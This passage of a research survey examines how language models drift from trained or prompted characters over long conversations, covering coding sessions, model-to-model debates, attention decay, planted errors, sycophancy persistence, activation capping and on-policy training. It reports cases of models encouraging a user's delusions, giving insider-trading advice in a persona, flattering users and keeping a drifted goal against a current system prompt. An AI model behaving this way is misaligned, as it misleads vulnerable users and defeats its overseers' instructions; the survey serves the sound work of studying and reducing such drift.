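The personas faded even though the prompt was still in the history, since the conversations never exceeded the amount of text the models could process. Larger models kept their personas better, though imperfectly. They may follow prompts more reliably, so this result doesn't show that their trained characters are weaker. The experiment measures a model's trained character only when it competes with a prompted persona, and nobody in these conversations tried to argue the model out of either.

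### The default shifts in coding sessions

Ding and colleagues studied *coding agents*, chatbots that read and edit files and run programs, often taking many steps between user messages. They collected 57 sessions from 29 people who used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. For their main comparison, they tested 23 models at 12 points in a single Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

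At each point, the researchers asked five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge scored a reply 3 if it disclaimed personal preferences and 0 if it named a favourite without qualification. The drift gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. The table gives some of the scores.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
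| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | +0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Ding and colleagues leave open why Opus 4.1 did not drift. The filler score suggests this is partly because the model already stated its preferences freely and had little reticence to lose. Llama 3.3 is a better example of stability because it started with a high score and kept it. Factual questions, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested on them.

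The gap also varies widely among newer models. In tests from September 2026, it was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

Whether a gap like this is a departure from character depends on the character the developer wanted. Anthropic trains for curiosity and open-mindedness, and a model that says it enjoys Python may be closer to that than one that denies having any preferences. Still, the result shows that a model can give a different kind of answer to the same question in a long session than in a fresh conversation, which a test limited to fresh conversations would miss.

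The researchers found a clearer change in a test without a judge, in which they asked for one command on a single line, with no introduction or formatting. Four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Newer models mostly passed strict format tests even after long sessions.

Most of the 23 models were given a history they had not written. The session came from a Claude model, so for GPT-5 or Llama the experiment measures the influence of another model's text. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the models on their own sessions.

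### Models in conversation with each other

When two models talk to each other, no human is there to bring either one back to its usual role. Studies have found drift in such conversations. In a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, Llama 2 70B drifted within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* later traced drift in models' internal activity.

Ko and Geiping ran debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. In some debates, both sides were copies of the same model. They converted the replies to embeddings and found that the debates began in much the same region but moved towards different regions, which they call *attractors*, depending on the model. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did runs in which neither side had a position to defend.

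One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker evidence than it appears. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies, and interpret any value above 1 as separation. But this ratio exceeds 1 whenever the replies vary at all, and it equals 2 for two models whose replies are spread identically around the same centre. Their eight values range from 1.5 to 4.1, and four are below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own endpoint.

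When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. The effect ranged from 68% for one pair of GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' endpoints, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way. Every model moved even more in directions unrelated to its partner, though part of that movement may be ordinary variation between runs.

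The models also picked up habits from each other. Partners of GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering, and partners of Claude Haiku talked more about the conversation itself. The GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok held an extreme position throughout. These results are closer to the café case than the coding sessions are, because the developer wants to prevent the chatbot from flattering users or giving up its position.

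The best-known example of an attractor comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Ko and Geiping recount that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to exchanging symbols with very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The writer Scott Alexander suggests that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, so a small tendency compounds.

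This pattern is hard to classify as a sign of either a strong or a weak trained character. Its regularity suggests that it comes from training, yet the result is far from how a useful assistant behaves. It also depends on a partner with the same tendency. The café owner would not answer the adviser's warmth with more warmth for 30 turns, and a task would give the model something else to write about. In the debates, Claude Haiku 4.5's most distinctive habit was commenting on the conversation.

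### Does drift level off?

Drift must level off eventually because every measure of lapses has a maximum, such as 100% for a lapse rate or the complete loss of a persona. The practical questions are how soon it levels off and at what level. Even a stable lapse rate can be far too high, as in the two-state model, where it settled at 17% with a 5% chance of recovery per turn.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level, or equilibrium. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which they reminded of the original goal. They measured drift with the *KL divergence*, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token and is 0 when these are identical. In one task, the user asked for a formal text in three bullet points and then made increasingly contradictory requests over 8 turns. In another, the models played customers of a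 shop or an airline.

The divergence $D_t$ fluctuated but did not keep growing. To estimate where it would settle, the researchers fitted the equation

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above $D^* = -a/b$ and rise when it is below. $D^*$ is the estimated equilibrium, where the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal during the conversation.

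A negative $b$ does not by itself show that anything pulls the model back. If $D_t$ were pure noise around a fixed value, independent from turn to turn, a lower value would still usually follow a high one, and $b$ would be near −1. In a series of only 8 to 10 turns, even a quantity that wanders freely tends to give a negative estimate. It is also hard to infer the eventual level from such short runs. If the chances of lapsing and of recovering are both 1% per turn, the two-state model gives a lapse rate of 9% at turn 10, but the rate eventually approaches 50%. The study also measures how well models follow a stated goal, often while playing the user, which is different from how well they maintain a trained disposition.

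The coding sessions are better evidence because they are much longer. Ding and colleagues tracked Claude Sonnet 5 through all 57 and found no session with a clear upward trend in the gap. On average, the gap was 0.04 points smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. It also hardly changed when the agent compacted its history by replacing older material with a summary.

The shift began early, though how early depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was already 0.68 after a single agent step. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25, which is about three user turns at that session's average pace. Errors can't have accumulated much in one step, so for Sonnet 4.5 at least, most of the shift must come from the kind of text in the history. In other tests by Ding and colleagues, shuffling the session or replacing it with an unrelated one produced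 about the same gap as the original, which also points to covariate shift without compounding error.

The prompted personas instead declined gradually, approaching the default over tens of rounds. The two results are compatible because a coding session changes the setting at once, while a prompt may lose influence slowly as other text accumulates.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that went against the safeguards. This would be drift in the strict sense, because the same kind of message gets a worse reply later on. It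 would also be a departure from trained behaviour, and so evidence of weakness in what training had produced.

OpenAI later said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The meaning of this figure depends on whether it counts replies or whole conversations. If 95% of replies were satisfactory and failures were independent, only 8% of 50-turn conversations would have no failures. If 95% of 50-turn conversations had no failures, the failure rate would be about 0.1% per turn. In either case, the figure wouldn't show whether the failure rate rises during a conversation. OpenAI would need to compare early and late turns to measure that.

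A long history can also matter because it can reveal more about the user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates for cases where signs of risk emerge gradually. A model could reply to each message just as it would have at turn 1 and still fail such a user, because no single message shows the danger. A test that measures only changes in the model's manner would rate that model as perfectly stable.

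Tests before release can miss problems that appear only in long use. In 2026, OpenAI reported unwanted behaviour in an internal model that it had designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour, which appeared during limited, monitored use. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had observed, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access. The model was a working agent rather than a conversational chatbot, but a developer who tests a chatbot's character only in short exchanges runs the same risk.

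## Do the model's own replies cause the drift?

Suppose the café adviser concedes at turn 12 and again at turns 15, 16 and 18. The first concession may have led to the others, the owner may have become more insistent, or a system prompt telling the model to be candid may have lost influence.

Another possibility is that the model treats its earlier replies as evidence of which character it is playing, so after one concession it continues as the kind of adviser who concedes. These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

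| Possible cause | Effect of replacing earlier lapses with good replies, with the user's messages unchanged | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier lapses lead to later ones | Fewer later lapses | A lapse raises the chance of another, even on the same question |
| The user's messages pull the model away | None | The lapse rate depends on the latest messages |
| The opening instruction loses influence | None | Repeating the instruction restores the character |
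| The model infers its character from its earlier replies | Fewer later lapses | Lapses that another model wrote also do harm, and one lapse does less harm after many good replies |

### Earlier replies as evidence of character

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how a model's own output can mislead it. They imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without access to what the expert knew, correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

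Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, here the position of the prize, and $a$ the action. If the expert chose $a$, the action is evidence about $\theta$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta).$$

If the model chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$, the action is not evidence about $\theta$. The correct belief is then $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$, where "do" marks an action the model chose itself. Ordinary next-token prediction uses the first formula for all text, including text the model wrote.

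In a longer example, an imitator plays five slot machines after learning from an expert who usually picks the best one. In one run, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only 5 times. Imitators that learned only from their winnings ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs shown.

For a chatbot, $\theta$ could be the character it is playing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 90% probability of playing a candid adviser, who concedes in 2% of replies, and a 10% probability of playing an accommodating one, who concedes in 50%. Its chance of conceding in the first reply is 6.8%. If it concedes and treats that as evidence of which character it is playing, the probability of the accommodating adviser rises to 74% and the chance of another concession to 37%. If it had given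 five replies without conceding before that concession, the chance of another would be only about 6%.

This kind of inference is sometimes right. A text by a blunt author usually stays blunt, so a model that imitates many authors has to keep the manner it began with. The inference does harm when a chance slip is enough to change the character. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the rest of the history already makes the hidden fact clear. Training on 5,000 candid replies might make the adviser's character clear at turn 1, but none of those examples shows which character is speaking after a concession.

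The proposed remedy works like DAgger but is meant to correct the bias from hidden information. A model that can match the expert exactly hardly needs DAgger, but this bias remains no matter how large the model is or how much recorded data it has.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside models instead of judging their replies. For each token a language model processes, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts. Another model discarded the replies that did not show the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens in the remaining replies. They also averaged the activations for replies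 each model gave as its ordinary self.

The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the ordinary average and the mean of the role averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar h_k.$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average for ordinary replies, $\bar h_k$ is the average for role $k$, and $K$ is the number of roles the model played fully. The position of a reply is the projection of its activations onto this direction, $\langle h, v\rangle$. A high value means the model is close to its ordinary assistant character. The direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, Qwen, prompted to be a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience.

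The axis tracks some dispositions better than others. In a parallel analysis of 240 traits, calm was near the assistant end, and bitter and flippant were near the opposite end. But an adviser who politely endorses the mortgage could look like an ordinary assistant, so the axis might miss a loss of candour.

Lu and colleagues studied drift in three language models by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The tested models stayed close to their ordinary character in coding and writing. All three moved far from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, regardless of which of three other models played the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so an instruction losing its influence can't explain the drift. Length alone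 can't explain it either, because the coding conversations had the same 15-turn limit.

The researchers then tested how well the latest user message predicted the next reply's position. They converted about 15,000 messages to embeddings and fitted a regression. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the messages accounted for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the reply's position, but only 0.10 for the change in position since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it.

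This counts against pure compounding. If each reply added a small deviation to all the earlier ones, the position would depend on the whole conversation, and the latest message alone would predict it poorly. The low figure for the change in position is also consistent with a model that responds mostly to the latest message, if neighbouring messages are similar. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position and the rest is independent noise. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain about a third of the variation in the change. That share falls to 10% if the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of about 0.56, which is plausible within one conversation.

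But the result does not rule out compounding, because users respond to what the model has written. In one case study, a simulated user told Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen became less guarded, the user made bigger claims, and Qwen eventually told the user, whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." If one lapse encourages the user to write a message that prompts the next lapse, errors would compound even though the latest message would still predict the model's position well.

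Another case shows that a model's earlier lapses don't always determine how it behaves for the rest of a conversation. A user asked Qwen to play a broker of information for insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice for several turns. The user then asked ordinary how-to questions, and Qwen's position returned to its normal range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, even though its earlier replies were still in the history.

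### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also intervened on the axis directly. Their method, *activation capping*, changes a layer's activations $h$ at every token by the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\left(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed and $v$ has length 1. If $\tau$ is 10 and the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds $3v$ and raises the position to 10. If the position is already 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

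The best setting placed $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in 912,000 sample replies, and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The researchers tested it on 1,100 prompts that used an assigned persona to draw out harmful answers. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. (In a summary of the study, Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50%.)

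The researchers also replayed the case studies with the same user messages and the cap in place. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised signs of suicidal distress that it had previously missed. The replays show that a model's position on the axis affects its replies, but they don't show what moved the model along the axis. Because the cap also improved the earlier replies, the final reply could be better either because it was capped or because the conversation before it was better. Removing the cap for only the final reply would separate these explanations. If the model still answered well, the improvement would be due to the earlier replies.

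None of the three models had training in long reasoning, apart from Qwen, whose reasoning mode the researchers turned off.

### The fading instruction

An older explanation of drift concerns *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In each of its many attention heads, the weights on all the earlier tokens add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt when the model writes token $t$ is

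$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$. If the weights were all equal, a prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to always reply in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and began to follow its partner's. A fading instruction would explain the first change but not the second, which suggests that the partner's messages also influenced the model. Ko and Geiping later saw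 a similar influence between different models in debates.

Kenneth Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, and found that the prompt's share of attention dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly level within a reply. If the head weighted all tokens equally, the share would instead fall with every token. They call attention decay a hypothesis because they had shown only that it occurs together with drift. Their method for increasing attention to the prompt kept the model closer to its instruction than two alternatives did for the same loss of performance.

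Later tests partly support the hypothesis. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a causal experiment with results consistent with attention decay. Increasing attention to the instruction made models follow it more, though they also started to echo its wording. In multi-turn conversations, making the increase larger as the text got longer worked no better than keeping it constant.

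In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating the instruction reduces drift. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the whole persona description reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Fading may still cause more than about a third of the drift, because the fixed schedule showed the model the repeated text for just 3 of its 14 replies, and a more frequent reminder might have done more. A note that named the behaviours that had become too weak or too strong reduced drift by 87%, but it added new information to the reminder.

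A model trained to have a disposition may have no instruction in its prompt that could lose influence as the conversation grows. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, which are used to compute every token, however long the conversation is. Attention could still matter indirectly if the effect of training depends on text that gets less weight as the history grows.

### Planted errors

The most direct test for compounding is to change the model's earlier replies and see whether later ones change. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with an addition task. The model had a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong.

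Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of errors and measured models' accuracy at turn 100. After a history without errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, even though the history stayed the same length. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long histories better but were no less sensitive to errors in them. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect.

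By contrast, Qwen3 reasoning models that wrote out their thoughts before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Their thoughts did not refer back to those answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect, so the training for reasoning seems to matter.

The café adviser could benefit in the same way if it formed its opinion of the loan from scratch at each turn, because the first café's losses are still in the conversation history. It is less clear how reasoning would protect a manner such as calmness, which the model can't derive from facts about the business.

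*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested something closer to a disposition. Models managed a simulated investment fund and were told to maximise profit, but they also received messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. Starting with no history, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave them the history of GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Reasoning models resisted more, but only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal.

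These models continued mistakes they had not made, as we would expect if a model infers its role from whatever text appears in the assistant's turns. But the drifted history also contained existing investments, and some models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones. This behavior is partly a failure to undo past decisions rather than a change of character.

In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, which shows that a model's own past conduct could outweigh a clear, current instruction. The reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models mostly switched.

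### Removing the earlier replies

Jinnan Li and colleagues held the user's messages fixed and replaced the model's earlier replies with neutral ones, which raised scores by only 0.027 on average. The effects on some types of task were much larger. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because earlier drafts were useful there. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong result, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures.

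They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. That figure exaggerates the effect of the replacements, because rerunning a conversation can change the result even without an edit. The researchers therefore compared edited and unedited reruns for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Replacing a single reply still raised the score by 0.085 on average, and replacing all of them raised it by 0.36. The effect of replacing a reply was almost the same however far it was from the end of the conversation.

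*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models answer questions about videos. Deleting the earlier replies raised the accuracy of all six models by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, but recovered only part of the accuracy they had lost by answering in a conversation.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examines whether the length of the history could be responsible. A judge model found errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The researchers took the 96 cases in the three main categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carry-over in the new answers. This result is weaker than it sounds, since an error can hardly carry over from a reply that has been removed. In one answer, however, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong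 in my earlier replies", taking responsibility for text it had not written.

These experiments measure whether models complete tasks, but *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) studies something closer to character. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini answered therapy-style questions, either in one long conversation or in a fresh chat for each question. The researchers counted recurring themes, such as accounts of training as a formative and painful event. The fresh chats produced 96% as many themes as the long conversations. But the themes became more frequent over the long conversations and less frequent over the matching series of fresh chats. The difference between the two trends was 0.61 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The history therefore strengthened a tendency the models already showed without it. The fresh chats removed the user's earlier questions as well as the models' replies, so the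 replies may not have been the cause.

### How much one lapse affects the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, estimated how strongly behaviour persists from one reply to the next. They studied wrong answers, refusals and *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. Their model has two states, like the earlier model of lapses and recoveries. The quantity of interest is

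$$\lambda = P(\text{lapse} \mid \text{lapse before}) - P(\text{lapse} \mid \text{no lapse before}).$$

$\lambda = 1 - e - r$, where $e$ is the chance of a new lapse and $r$ is the chance of recovery. If the previous reply makes no difference, $\lambda$ is 0. Its average over six datasets and three open models was 0.31. In the two-state model, a lapse would then raise the chance of another by 31 percentage points in the next reply, 10 in the one after and 3 in the third.

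But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other. A model that refuses one question about weapons will probably refuse the next, whether or not its first refusal is in the context. When the researchers shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as the history having less influence when the topic changes, but shuffling would also reduce the persistence if it came only from the similarity of neighboring questions.

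A further test with Llama 3.1 8B helps separate these explanations by comparing answers to the same question after a previous reply that showed the behaviour and after one that did not. The table gives $\lambda$ in percentage points.

| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions in a row, three models | Same question, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 13 | 3 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 12 | 3 |
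| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 33 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 14 | 13 |

Holding the question fixed reduces the effect of the previous reply to between 3 and 20 points. Much of the apparent persistence of refusals seems to come from the questions. For sycophancy, the behaviour most like the adviser's concessions, the effect is still 13 to 20 points. The previous reply may not account for all of this, because the researchers compared conversations that had turned out differently instead of editing one reply, so the histories could differ in other ways.

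An effect of 20 points would matter, but it would fall far short of making failure permanent. With a 2% chance of a new lapse, $\lambda = 0.2$ means the model has a 22% chance of lapsing again after a lapse and a 78% chance of recovering. The long-run lapse rate would be 2.5% instead of 2%.

Reasoning did not clearly remove persistence here. Two of the three open models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, are reasoning models. $\lambda$ was between 2 and 23 points for GPT-5 with low reasoning, and between −1 and 40 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures come from runs of similar questions, so they probably overstate the effect of the previous reply.

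### The swap experiment

None of these studies tests a disposition such as candour by comparing a model's own replies with an expert's while holding the user's messages fixed. Such an experiment could have four steps for the café adviser.

1. Let the model talk to simulated café owners for 20 turns, and save all the conversations.
2. Make three versions of each history. One keeps the model's own replies, one has an expert's replies to the same messages, and one has a neutral placeholder for every reply.
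3. Have the model write a new reply to the owner's last message after each version. Even the unedited version needs a new reply, because a rerun alone can change the result.
4. Have a judge who can't see the assistant's earlier replies decide which of the new ones are lapses.

In the earlier invented example, the model lapsed 15% of the time after its own replies and 9% after the author's. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 460 histories per version. If the two rates are equal, the model's earlier lapses have no direct effect. Maiya and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment when they put a single untrained reply at the start of a conversation.

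The placeholder version tests whether good replies prevent lapses or bad replies only cause them. If the model lapses less after the expert's replies than after placeholders, good replies protect it, as we would expect if the model infers its character from them. Another version could use lapses written by a different model. If these led to as many further lapses as the model's own, the cause would be the content of the replies rather than who wrote them. If there is a system prompt, repeating it before the last message would test whether the model drifts because the prompt's influence fades.

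Some of the owner's messages will not fit the new replies. "I'm glad you agree" makes no sense after a candid warning, so the developer should leave out such messages or write a script that avoids them. Because fixed messages don't change with the model's replies, they also hide any compounding that happens through the user. Jinnan Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method.

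A second comparison can measure how much of the effect comes from the owner's reaction. The developer copies a conversation in which the model conceded at turn 12 and replaces the concession in the copy with a candid reply. The simulated owner then responds freely in both versions until turn 20. If the lapse rate at turn 20 differs between the two versions by 10 points when the owner responds freely, but by only 6 when her messages are fixed, the other 4 points come from her reaction to the concession.

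## Do characters taught from examples last?

Most drift studies so far have tested characters that came from a prompt or from a developer's general training, so they don't directly show whether a character taught from examples lasts. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It used several training methods to teach a small model to play characters from books, then measured how well the model stayed in character over 60 turns. Supervised fine-tuning did worst, and a method that trains on the model's own conversations did best. This fits the theory of compounding error, but the methods also differed in other ways that could explain much of the gap.

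### Learning from a better-informed copy

OSPD stands for on-policy self-distillation. In *distillation*, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives each token. Here the student and the teacher are nearly the same model, but they get different descriptions of the character. The teacher gets a profile of about 2,000 tokens that covers the character's identity, personality, knowledge, style of speech and history. The student gets a summary of about 100 tokens. For Sherlock Holmes, the summary describes him as a brilliant, arrogant and detached detective, while the full profile adds that he has published on tobacco ash and speaks in clipped sentences when he makes deductions.

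The extra information makes the teacher better at the role. Before any training, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 76.2 out of 100 for staying in character with full profiles and 58.1 with summaries. The student can therefore learn from the teacher without a stronger model or a human author. Training repeats these steps:

1. The student plays the character in a conversation with another copy of Qwen 2.5 7B. This partner chats naturally about 70% of the time and otherwise asks questions that test the character.
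2. GPT-5.1 checks the replies and the conversation as a whole, and discards those that are too far out of character. About 72% pass.
3. The teacher reads the same conversation with the full profile. For every token in the student's replies, it computes the probabilities it would have given to each possible token at that point.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also trains on authored dialogues, which count for half as much in the loss.
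5. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, so that the teacher improves slowly without changing abruptly.

In the first stage, the conversations last 20 turns and the student gets a 500-token version of the profile. In the second, they last 40 turns and the student gets only the character's identity and personality. As in DAgger, the student produces the histories and an expert with more information supplies the targets, but this expert gives probabilities instead of writing a reply.

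Let $S_k$ be the student's probabilities for token $k$ and $T_k$ the teacher's. The loss on the student's conversations is

$$\sum_k \left[(1-\alpha_k)\,\mathrm{KL}(S_k \,\|\, T_k) + \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(T_k \,\|\, S_k)\right].$$

Both terms are KL divergences. The first mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, and the second mainly for neglecting tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. The weight $\alpha_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the teacher's uncertainty. When Holmes discusses tobacco ash, the teacher is usually confident, so $\alpha_k$ is low and the student learns to be exact. When he greets a visitor, many wordings would do, so $\alpha_k$ is high and the student keeps some variety.

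### From 10 to 60 turns

Xu and colleagues compared OSPD with methods that included supervised fine-tuning, distillation from a separate 72-billion-parameter teacher, and multi-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for staying in character. All the models saw only the summary during the test. An automatic score from 0 to 100 measured how well the replies matched the character's profile.

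| Training method | Conversations the model trained on | Score at 10 turns | Score at 60 turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Authored | 82.0 | 60.0 | −22.0 |
| Distillation from a larger model | Not its own | – | – | −16.5 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Its own | 86.0 | 74.0 | −12.0 |
| OSPD | Its own, plus authored dialogues | 88.2 | 83.0 | −5.2 |

Scores fell less for the two methods that trained on the model's own conversations than for the other two. OSPD kept its advantage in conversations longer than those used in training. Its score was 84.1 at turn 40, the length of the longest training conversations, and fell by only another 1.1 points by turn 60. Xu and colleagues report that every method got worse faster after that, which they attribute to the limited amount of text the model can use.

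They say the decline was slow because long practice conversations taught the student to recover from small deviations before these grew. The theory predicts this, but they did not measure recovery. Their filter also removed the conversations with the worst lapses, so the student had little chance to learn to recover from a serious one.

The prompts are a bigger problem for this explanation. The fine-tuned model had learned from dialogues with full profiles, but in the test it got summaries. When Xu and colleagues tested the models with both kinds of prompt on CharacterBench, a standard role-playing test scored from 1 to 5, the ranking of the methods depended on the prompt.

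| Model | Score with full profile | Score with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.81 | 2.91 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.23 | 3.00 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 4.35 | 3.39 |
| OSPD | 4.08 | 3.51 |

Supervised fine-tuning beat OSPD when the model had full profiles. It had taught the model to use a profile well, but hardly helped when the profile was missing. The fine-tuned model therefore faced a covariate shift from the first turn, before it had made any mistakes. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned Holmes in one sample conversation gave a bland, general answer when asked about tobacco ash at turn 8. He did not mention his own research, which the summary leaves out.

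A missing profile lowers the score at every turn, so it does not by itself explain why the gap widened. It could if later questions depended more on the missing details, and Xu and colleagues say that their long conversations did probe more deeply into the characters' pasts. They also trained a version of OSPD in which the student could still read the character's history during the second stage, and so had less need to learn it. This version scored 0.3 points below the standard one at 10 turns and 3.5 points below it at 60. Both versions practised on their own conversations, so the difference came from how much they had learned about the character. At least some of the decline with length therefore comes from missing knowledge rather than accumulated errors.

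This matters less for a disposition such as candour, which does not require biographical facts. When the untrained model had to work from the summary, its score fell by 28.5 points for knowledge and 25.7 for history, but only 12.8 for personality. Having only a short description, or none, could therefore harm the café adviser less than it harms a fictional detective.

To isolate the effect of on-policy training, Xu and colleagues replaced the student's own conversations with others and kept the rest of the method the same. The CharacterBench score fell from 3.51 to 3.29, a loss of about 43% of OSPD's lead over supervised fine-tuning. Training on the student's own conversations evidently helped, but the comparison includes only overall benchmark scores, so it does not show whether this training slowed the decline between 10 and 60 turns.

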